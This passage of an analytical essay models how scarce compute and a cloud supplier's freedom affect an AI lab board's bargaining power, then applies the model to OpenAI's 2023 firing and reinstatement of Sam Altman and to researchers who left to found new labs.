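| Order of arrival | B adds | S adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, S, C | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| B, C, S | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| S, B, C | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| S, C, B | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| C, B, S | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C, S, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 18.3 | 38.3 | 43.3 |

The shortage has reduced the staff's share by nearly half, as we would expect if they need somebody else's machines. It has also reduced the board's share by more than a third, and the supplier gains what both have lost. Microsoft was in the supplier's position in November 2023, when it offered to employ OpenAI's staff.

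Now suppose the supplier is barred from serving people who leave. The staff and the supplier can produce nothing without the board, so the board adds 100 instead of 40 whenever it arrives last. Its six additions now total 230, and its average is 38.3. The staff no longer add 60 by joining the supplier, so their average falls to 28.3, and the supplier's falls to 33.3 for the same reason.

The board's share is thus 30 when compute is abundant, and either 18.3 or 38.3 when it is scarce. Whether scarcity strengthens or weakens the board depends on whom the supplier may serve.

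In practice, a supplier may be only partly free. It might have old chips to offer, or new ones after a year's delay. The lab might also sue to stop leavers from using its trained models. Let x be the value that departing staff and the supplier could produce together. In a shortage, the board's share is then 38.3 − x/3, which equals 30 when x is 25. On these numbers, scarcity strengthens the board if leavers could rebuild less than a quarter of the project's value, and weakens it if they could rebuild more.

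The board could also pay the supplier for a restriction. The board gains 20 from one and the supplier loses 10, so any price between 10 and 20 would leave both better off and the staff worse off. But managers usually negotiate supply contracts, and in this dispute they oppose the board, so they have little reason to ask for a clause that would make it harder for them to leave.

A restriction also has to hold when someone wants to break it. If the supplier could get out of its promise by paying damages, those damages would have to be at least 35 for the board to be as strong as it was when compute was abundant.

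Owning the machines would help the board most. With the supplier out of the bargaining, the board could produce 20 alone, the staff nothing alone, and the two together 100. The board would get 60 and the staff 40.

### Replacing the staff

The board's share also depends on what it could do without its current staff. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, argues that an entrepreneur who wants outside finance must commit to making the people in the firm replaceable, including the entrepreneur. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, suggest that AI could make people replaceable throughout the economy. In their model, headquarters and two local managers also divide the gains by the Shapley value. While the managers' knowledge exists only in their heads, they should own the equipment they use, because ownership encourages them to invest in their work. Once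 AI can record and share that knowledge, it may be more efficient for headquarters to own everything.

Their question is which arrangement produces the most, not who wins a dispute. Still, an AI lab that had recorded its researchers' methods, or could use AI to do much of their work, would depend less on any one team. Suppose this raised the value that the board and a supplier could produce without the current staff from 20 to 50. If the supplier were free to serve staff who left, the staff's share would fall by 10, but the board would gain only 5. The other 5 would go to the supplier, because replacements, whether human or AI, would also need compute.

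### Several suppliers

A single supplier is an extreme case, since several companies can host a frontier lab. Suppose two suppliers each have enough spare capacity for the whole project. Applying the same method to four parties gives these shares.

| Two suppliers, scarce compute | Board | Staff | Both suppliers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both free to serve leavers | 22.5 | 49.2 | 28.3 |
| One restricted | 27.5 | 44.2 | 28.3 |
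| Both restricted | 47.5 | 34.2 | 18.3 |

Competition between two suppliers reduces their combined share. Most of what they lose goes to the staff if both are free to serve leavers, and to the board if both are restricted. As the number of free suppliers grows, the shares approach the 30 and 70 of abundant compute. Restricting the first of two suppliers adds only 5 to the board's share, while restricting the second adds another 20. A promise from a lab's main cloud company therefore helps the board little if another company with spare machines has promised nothing.

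These figures assume that either supplier could do the whole job. A lab that needs both at once must get the consent of two companies instead of one. An experiment on start-up funding suggests that even partial substitutes may help less than theory predicts. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining* (Kagan, Hyndman and Qi, 2026) compared entrepreneurs negotiating with one large investor to those negotiating with two smaller ones. In theory, two should be better, because the entrepreneur can walk away from one and still get some money from the other. When every negotiation succeeded, however, entrepreneurs in the experiment kept about eight percentage points more equity with one investor than with two. Those with two investors were more likely to get at least some funding, so average profits were about the same. When the entrepreneur could survive without investment, one investor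 was clearly better.

The experiment's investors are a loose analogy for cloud companies. Each of the two brought only part of the money, so the experiment is most relevant to an AI lab that splits its work between clouds because no single one can supply enough compute. Such a lab shouldn't assume that having more suppliers makes it stronger.

### Reputation and loyalty

A supplier that helped one lab's staff defy their board might worry about losing other customers. Klein and colleagues think the fear of losing future business often enforces agreements that would be too expensive to take to court. That fear protects a board if the supplier has many similar customers who would disapprove of what it did. But chief executives usually choose the cloud company, and some might prefer one that had supported a chief executive against directors, so a supplier could gain business by helping staff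 defy a board.

Loyalty directly affects the staff's condition. Suppose the staff in the earlier example share the mission and value the constraint itself at 15. Staying is then worth 55 instead of 40, and without a job offer from a rival lab, they leave only if their chance of getting compute exceeds about 81 per cent. But people can be loyal to the mission and still think the chief executive understands it better than the board does. In that case, loyalty makes the rebuilt project more attractive, and the board needs the shortage more than it would with staff who cared only about money.

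Neither the staff nor the company is really a single party. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) discuss the objection that property-rights theory describes owner-managed firms better than large companies. In an owner-managed firm, the person with the legal right to exclude people also knows the machines and the workers. A lab's directors formally have that right but depend on managers to inform them and carry out their orders, so the example may overstate what a real board could do with its share.

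### A board that doesn't want a share

The Shapley value divides money, but a nonprofit board or a group of trustees with no financial stake may not want any. Its share can still measure how expensive a rule it could impose. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the project's value from 100 to 75. The board could compensate the others for the lost 25 out of its own share if that share were 30 or 38.3, but not if it were the 18.3 it gets when compute is scarce and the supplier is free.

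Bargaining doesn't have to follow Shapley's formula, and a VoxEU article on Hart's work says economists have no perfect model of it. A simpler test is to ask how much a rule could reduce the total of 100 before leaving became worthwhile. If compute is scarce but the supplier is free, the staff and the supplier can produce 60 without the board, so a board that everyone knew would never compromise could impose a rule that reduced the total by up to 40. The limit is also 40 when compute is abundant, because the staff can then produce 60 alone. If compute is scarce and the supplier is restricted, leaving produces nothing, and the board could in principle insist on a rule that eliminated nearly the whole 100. By this test, as with the Shapley value, restricting the supplier strengthens the board. Unlike with the Shapley value, scarcity doesn't weaken the board when the supplier is free, because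 the limit is 40 whether compute is scarce or abundant.

Such a refusal may be hard to believe, because directors who care about safety also care about what happens after people leave. If the supplier is free to serve the departing staff, refusing to compromise could move most of the work to a company where the directors have no authority. A director who thinks this is more dangerous than a weak rule will accept the weak rule, and the staff can use that in the negotiations. If the supplier is restricted from serving them, refusal would stop this project, although rival labs would continue theirs. A board that cares only about the mission could therefore give in sooner than one that wants money, even with the same legal powers and the same shortage of chips.

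The model also assumes that everyone knows these values, that bargaining costs nothing and that the parties always reach the best available agreement. Under these assumptions, a threat to leave would change the board's decision without anyone leaving. Real disputes can move faster than people can establish who has spare chips or what a contract allows. A board may give in to an offer the supplier could not have honoured, or dismiss one it should have taken seriously.

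## Did compute decide the outcome when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

Compute probably helped decide the outcome, because Microsoft offered to employ all of OpenAI's staff and provide the compute for their work. This made it plausible that they would continue the same work without the board. The staff also had several reasons to want Altman back that did not depend on compute, including money, loyalty and the board's refusal to explain itself.

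### From the firing to the return

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. According to Time, the other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

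In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. When the independent directors asked for evidence, Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

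At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman. Their public statement gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few others. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

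The next day, according to a report in The Verge relayed by Fortune (2023), the directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman but then wavered, missing a 5 p.m. deadline after which many staff were supposed to quit. The board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and that the talks ended very quickly.

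Microsoft was meanwhile preparing a place for the staff to go. In text messages that GeekWire found in court filings, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Altman on Saturday morning that he had an idea. That evening Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith wrote that his lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

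On Sunday 19 November the talks about Altman's return broke down. The board replaced Murati, who by then openly supported Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had said publicly that he wanted AI progress to slow down considerably. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

In a letter that appeared on Monday, staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. About 500 people had signed when the first reports came out, and eventually more than 700 of about 770 did, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. The remaining directors still refused to resign. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cited a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations who said the directors were prepared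 to test whether employees would quit.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The old directors won some concessions in return. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs, and Taylor was to oversee an investigation into the firing.

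Microsoft had a say in the choice of directors. On Tuesday Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Nadella later testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Summers joined the board even though Smith thought him "too risky".

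### What did Microsoft offer the staff?

Microsoft offered every OpenAI employee a job and said their pay would be similar. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, including the value of their unvested shares. That figure was not public at the time. According to the website Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report, the promise to match pay was verbal, and people doubted it, particularly when it came to equity.

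Microsoft's public promise of compute was vaguer. On the Monday, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher in On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work alone because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He declined to say how much money the new team would get. The next day, Axios' *Microsoft prepares for influx of OpenAI employees* (2023) cited a source who said Microsoft was preparing "training clusters", along with laptops and desks in San Francisco, so people could start work at once. Neither report gave a number of chips or a date. The staff letter, as quoted by Gulf News, mentioned Microsoft's assurance of positions but not compute.

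In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, the analysts Patel and Nishball (2023) estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 GPUs in 2024 and rent tens of thousands more. They expected one Arizona site, intended for OpenAI's training, to have over 75,000 GPUs by mid-2024. They thought Microsoft had planned to give OpenAI much more compute than its contract required and could redirect the surplus to the new team.

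Microsoft also had the right to use OpenAI's existing models. Patel and Nishball were less sure that it could use the data and code behind them. If it could, they thought the team could resume almost where it had stopped. Otherwise, they estimated a delay of four to six months. The team would have had to wait until 2024 for the Arizona site, but so would OpenAI if nobody had left. Moving to Microsoft would therefore have delayed the team's work on the next model only a little, provided Microsoft did what Patel and Nishball expected.

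Microsoft had planned much of this capacity for OpenAI, and Nadella was promising to support both Altman's team and whoever stayed at OpenAI. Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to order more chips to keep both promises. In the short run, though, it would have had to decide who got the machines.

Microsoft could also cut off OpenAI's computing power. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres and could not easily move them during a global shortage of GPUs. A cut-off would harm OpenAI before its lawyers reached a court. Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* that a significant part of Microsoft's latest investment was cloud computing, divided into instalments.

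There is little evidence that Microsoft used its power to cut off OpenAI's computing. Forbes reported that some investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening to withhold computing, but its sources were anonymous and described only a plan. Nadella repeatedly said in public that he would keep working with OpenAI. The directors may have worried about a cut-off anyway, because OpenAI ran on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff is much better documented, and Toner later said it had influenced her.

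### Four explanations

Several things happened at once that weekend, and people have explained the board's defeat in at least four ways. Each explanation leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Compute made leaving realistic | The board resists until the staff have somewhere to continue the work, then gives way |
| The staff had money to lose | Staff want Altman back at OpenAI more than they want to join him elsewhere, and worry about their shares |
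| The staff were loyal to Altman | People resign before anyone offers them machines or money, and would follow him even to a start-up |
| The board failed to explain itself | People with no shares in OpenAI, or with their own doubts about Altman, also turn against the board |

The order of events partly supports the compute explanation. The directors withstood the first resignations, the Saturday deadline and angry investors, and on Sunday they were still confident enough to appoint a new chief executive. They gave way about 48 hours after Nadella announced his plan. But they had reportedly come close to resigning on Saturday, before that announcement. Other pressures also grew on Monday, when the mass letter appeared and Sutskever changed his mind, leaving only three of the four directors who had voted for the firing still behind it.

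The best evidence comes from Toner, one of the directors the staff had to persuade. She testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its nonprofit mission. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Toner said Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit mission. She added that the offer made the staff's threats to leave significantly more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Toner was recalling events from more than two years earlier, and a director who lost may prefer to blame a powerful outsider rather than her own mistakes. The offer also included both compute and pay, and she discussed it as a whole, so we can't tell from her testimony how much the compute mattered.

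Money clearly mattered to the staff. They were about to sell some of their shares (strictly, rights to part of future profits) to the investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to end in early December, that the buyers hadn't yet sent the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Patel and Nishball put key employees' holdings at more than $10 million each. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* mentioned that a second sale, planned for early 2024, was also in doubt.

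DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes an employee who later told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". These anonymous recollections don't show what 700 people thought, but they fit the prediction that staff would rather have Altman back than move to Microsoft.

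Shares are a better explanation of why the staff wanted the board to reverse its decision than of why the board believed their threat to leave. Valuable shares normally discourage people from leaving, but the firing weakened that effect by putting the shares' value in doubt, and Microsoft's promise to match pay weakened it further. Shares also don't seem to explain Sutskever's actions, since he testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his.

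Loyalty best explains what employees did on the first day. Pachocki and the others resigned on Friday night, when they had no public offer from Microsoft, and Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too. On Saturday night, dozens of employees posted heart emojis in support of Altman, who was then planning a rival company. The letter is weaker evidence of loyalty because some employees felt pressure to sign it, according to Wccftech, which relays the same Business Insider report. Once most people had signed and Altman looked likely to return, anyone who hadn't signed would have stood out.

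The board's silence alienated people it might have won over. The letter's signers complained that the directors had provided no evidence for their allegations, according to PYMNTS. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on Saturday that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security, and called it a "breakdown in communication". Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, made investigating how the directors had removed Altman one of his first aims. Murati signed the letter even though she knew at least some of the evidence. Sutskever testified that many of the screenshots in his memo came from her.

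The directors later said more about the firing than they had at the time. At the trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). She and McCauley testified that he had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied, The Next Web reports. In depositions, they said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. He testified that the directors had rushed the process because they lacked experience.

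The outside review reached a similar view of the process. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from worries about product safety, finances or the pace of development. The summary also said the directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. However, Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

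A board that had prepared its case might have kept some of the staff, and perhaps Sutskever, even with Microsoft's offer open. So the revolt probably came from loyalty, money and the board's silence, and became much harder to resist because of Microsoft's offer. The offer worked partly because loyalty, money and the board's silence had already made so many people willing to sign the staff letter.

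### What if nobody with compute had wanted the staff?

Without Microsoft, Altman's obvious alternative was the new company he was already planning. Patel and Nishball thought starting one would have delayed the team by more than a year. The team would have had to rebuild GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and would have had "tremendous difficulty" getting enough compute to train a successor before Anthropic or Google did. Malik (2023) similarly argued that week that AI researchers are of little use to an employer without machines to build and run their models on.

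Without Microsoft, a threat by OpenAI's employees to continue the same work elsewhere would therefore have been weak, but they could still have credibly threatened to quit. Nadella told Swisher that there was a lot of competition for AI talent, and she replied that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, was already trying to hire OpenAI's people. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them all to "go to our competition". At the trial he said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. When chips and researchers are both scarce, a company with chips will usually want the researchers. Microsoft gave nearly everyone at OpenAI a way to go to the same place.

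Whether that mattered depends on which threat would have moved these directors. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director who believed that might accept the staff scattering among half a dozen employers, but would have much less reason to accept the whole team resuming work at Microsoft.

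Microsoft's offer made refusal less useful, though it did not do much more to harm the directors personally, since they had no shares to lose. This would explain why Toner later spoke of the best way to pursue the mission. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* predicted on the Monday after the firing that it would only move power to companies that might care even less about safety.

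Some of the staff were bluffing, but this also matters less than one might think. The directors couldn't know which of the 700 really meant to leave, but they could see the subsidiary and office Microsoft had arranged and its public promise of jobs. If the directors had refused to give in and only a third of the staff had left, the rest would have had to decide whether to stay at a lab with a failing share sale and fewer people who knew how to train its models. Many who had never wanted to work for Microsoft might then have left too.

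If no company with compute had been willing to take the team, the board could probably have held out longer and might have won better terms, such as more say over who replaced it. It is less clear that the board could have kept Altman out. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and was growing fast, so even if the board had won over the staff, it would still have needed new funding. Some investors were considering valuing their stakes at zero, which would have made raising money harder.

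### Did OpenAI guard against the wrong people?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as evidence of a design mistake at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The chapter takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies that start with a social purpose and then sell shares to the public.

Suppose such a company avoids polluting, and a bidder offers to buy it at a higher price because pollution would raise profits. Small shareholders may dislike pollution, but each knows that their own shares won't decide the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for what follows, and they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and start polluting before any bidder appears. They may also pollute because they wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise share value. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. The remedies they discuss,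 such as shares with extra votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation, all take power from ordinary shareholders.

OpenAI had gone about as far in that direction as a company can. No bidder could buy control of it, and its directors owed investors no duty to make a profit. The chapter argues that the pressure came instead from employees and Microsoft, the "superstakeholders" who had a share of future profits and something OpenAI could not do without. Employees often suffer when a company puts profit first, because it may cut wages or jobs, but AI researchers could easily find other work and had a great deal to gain from profit. Thrive's share purchase, completed in February 2024, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter concludes that making OpenAI a public benefit corporation would probably not have prevented any of this, though it admits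 that its account of the directors' thinking is speculation.

The best reply is that the chapter combines wanting profit with being hard to replace, when only the second gave anyone much power. OpenAI's venture investors wanted profit too, and Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that they were considering lawsuits. But they had no votes and no computing hardware, and Kahn thought any leverage they had came mainly through the employees, whose shares they could refuse to buy.

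In a 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company to make more money from selling cloud computing to OpenAI than from its investment, whose return was limited. A supplier with no stake in OpenAI would therefore have had much the same reason to want it to keep growing.

As remedies, the chapter suggests tying employees' shares to safety targets, or paying employees in cash raised through bonds that cost the company more if it abandons its mission. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that few investors would buy such bonds. Even if both remedies worked, they would change what employees want but not who owns the data centres. Employees paid only in cash could also leave more easily, because they would have no unvested shares to give up.

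The firing also may not have been a contest between mission and profit. The directors complained about Altman's honesty, and they didn't order anyone to stop training or delay a product. The staff letter accused them of undermining the mission, and many of the signatories may have believed that. Even employees with no shares might have revolted against directors who dismissed a popular chief executive and wouldn't say why. The events of November 2023 are therefore better evidence about a board's power to remove a leader than about its power to impose a safety rule.

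The chapter makes a stronger case about what happened afterwards. The directors who left included the two with the closest ties to groups worried about extreme risks from AI, and their replacements came from business and government. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety, and Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

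## Can researchers and founders leave and still get the compute they need?

Most researchers and founders who leave can get compute, but seldom enough to compete at the frontier. A researcher who joins another frontier lab uses that lab's compute. Well-known founders have repeatedly persuaded Google or Nvidia to supply them with compute, often in exchange for shares, but of the six new labs compared below, only Anthropic has clearly reached the frontier. People who leave AI work in protest don't need compute, and the lab they leave keeps all of its compute.

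### Moving to another lab

California law makes it easy for researchers to change labs. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete agreements, and since 2024 the state has barred employers from trying to enforce those signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so neither board can normally stop a researcher from joining a rival the following week. A lab can still sue people who take its files, but departing researchers will remember which experiments failed. In 2025 xAI accused a departing engineer of copying its secrets before starting a job at OpenAI. British courts do enforce reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some London staff to them for up to a year on full pay.

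Some evidence suggests that researchers choose employers partly for their compute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information in July 2025 that recruits wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most GPUs. He was recruiting at the time and had reason to play down the role of Meta's very large pay offers. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI is stronger evidence. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a safety team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and joined Anthropic the same month. He also complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, so compute was only one of his reasons.

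*The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found, however, that they generally rated talent above compute as a source of progress. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release and included many academics, who seldom try to build frontier models. Marciniak cites research showing that unequal access to compute makes it harder for academics to contribute to the field or check companies' claims, so those who want to study frontier models may have little choice of employer.

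New labs also lose people to richer ones. Nikita Statsenko of the Russian outlet Rb.ru reports that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has lost a third of its team, some of them to Meta. Two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. These researchers may have left for more compute, but they could also have left for better pay or because they had quarrelled with Murati.

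Unvested shares, however, discourage researchers from leaving. Labs usually grant shares that an employee earns over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Someone who leaves one year into a four-year grant worth $4 million gives up $3 million. A rival that wants the researcher can replace that money, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but nobody compensates a person who quits in protest, so unvested shares deter quitting in protest more than leaving for a rival. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had also used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report.

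### Founding a new lab

Founders have to find a supplier of their own. The table compares six labs whose founders came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

| Lab | Founders left | First large round | Compute supplier | What suppliers got | Model near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, around the end of 2020 | $124 million, 2021 | Google, later also Amazon | Shares and cloud fees | Yes |
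| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | OpenAI, May 2024 | $1 billion, 2024 | Google, later also Nvidia | Shares, fees and joint technical work | No public model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI, September 2024 | $2 billion, 2025 | Google, with Nvidia systems due in 2027 | Fees; for Nvidia, also shares and joint technical work | Not yet |
| Mirendil | Anthropic, by June 2026 | $200 million, 2026 | Google | Cloud fees | Not shown |
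| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind, by June 2026 | $1.1 billion, 2026 | Google | Cloud fees | Not shown |
| Discovery Loop | Google, August 2026 | $1.2 billion, 2026 | Google | Shares, fees and joint research | Not shown |

Google supplies all six. Mowry (2026), writing for Google in *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications*, says that nearly every major AI lab uses its cloud. Google also supplies people who have just left its own lab. On 5 August 2026 both technical co-leads of its Gemini models, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to found Discovery Loop with two colleagues (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). In a memo that day, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company would be a founding investor in the new lab and its cloud partner (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). By December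 the lab had 43 people, and Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, claimed that it was running experiments on a scale comparable to much larger organisations, though he did not say how many chips it used.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the big cloud companies profit from demand for compute whichever developer wins. This may help explain why Google supplies its competitors. A start-up that raises a billion dollars will pay much of it to its cloud provider, and if the provider also owns shares, it gains again when the start-up succeeds. Google couldn't have stopped Dean and Vinyals from leaving, but supplying them with compute let it keep a stake in their work and made Microsoft or Amazon less likely to get one.

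Competition between chip makers also helps founders. SSI, which Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, relied mainly on Google's TPUs for its first two years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Nvidia both bought shares in SSI in 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. In July 2026 Nvidia invested again and agreed to supply systems that would increase SSI's compute tenfold. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* points out that the deal helps Nvidia fend off Google, a rival chip supplier. According to estimates in StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*, Nvidia invested about $5 billion in the lab, which has around 33 people and no public product.

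SSI gave Nvidia shares and, according to NVIDIA (2026), "rare access" to its closely guarded research before they entered the partnership. Sutskever had set up the lab to pursue only safe superintelligence, without the distraction of products. Two of the largest sellers of AI chips now own part of it. The companies haven't published their contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether either supplier also got a say in how SSI uses its machines.

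New labs can get older chips quickly but wait much longer for large numbers of new ones. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, announced its $200 million round at the end of June 2026. By 6 August it was already using a cluster of TPU v5p chips, a model Google introduced in 2023, and was waiting for Nvidia systems. Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, and Nvidia plans to start deploying at least a gigawatt of its systems for her lab, Thinking Machines, in early 2027. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) describes a gigawatt as a threshold that only the largest labs have approached. Thinking Machines signed another deal, with Google, in April 2026 to have compute for training in the meantime, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar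 Google Cloud Deal*.

In the staff's decision set out earlier, p, the chance of finding a supplier, is already close to 1 for famous founders. The shortage instead reduces V, the value of the rebuilt project, because the project starts small and gets large numbers of new machines about two years late. Some of that wait may be voluntary. When the Nvidia deal was announced, Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up, which suggests it hadn't needed so many chips before.

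People who leave a lab can catch up, as Anthropic did. It released its first Claude model about two years after its founding, and its Claude Fable 5.2 led a broad index of model ability in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Thinking Machines is well behind. It released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, in July 2026. Its newer Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. A larger version of Inkling 2 would probably score higher.

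xAI took a different route to the frontier. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023, built a data centre instead of relying on a cloud company, and had a competitive model by early 2025. Money did buy capacity at short notice in that case, but few founders can raise as much as Musk.

These examples probably make leaving look easier than it is, since teams that fail to find a supplier rarely announce it. They are also weak evidence about a sudden revolt, because none of the founders in the table tried to take most of a lab's staff with them while its board objected. These founders had months to negotiate, and their suppliers could plan around other customers.

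### The price of entry

The cost people often quote for a model covers only the final training run, which produces the version a lab releases. Most of the computing happens earlier, in experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs.

Final runs have since become more expensive. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that their cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4's cost.

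A low estimate of the entry price assumes that a lab needs $500 million of final runs a year and that these are still a tenth of its research compute:

$500 million ÷ 0.10 = $5 billion a year

A higher estimate starts from what a leading lab spends now. Between July and September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or close to $40 billion a year. Some of that serves customers, which a new lab doesn't have. OpenAI used about half of its compute that way in 2025, and the same proportion at Anthropic would leave:

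$40 billion × 0.5 = $20 billion a year

The next table shows how long each lab's first large round would last at those rates if it spent everything on compute.

| Lab | First large round | At $5 billion a year | At $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil | $200 million | 15 days | 4 days |
| SSI | $1 billion | 73 days | 18 days |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 80 days | 20 days |
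| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 88 days | 22 days |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | 146 days | 37 days |

Anthropic's founders faced much lower costs. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's best model when they left, at around $5 million. If experiments also brought the total to ten times that, a year of frontier research cost about $50 million, and Anthropic's first $124 million would have covered two and a half years. On these rough figures, the cost of entry has risen at least a hundredfold since 2021, while first funding rounds have grown perhaps tenfold.

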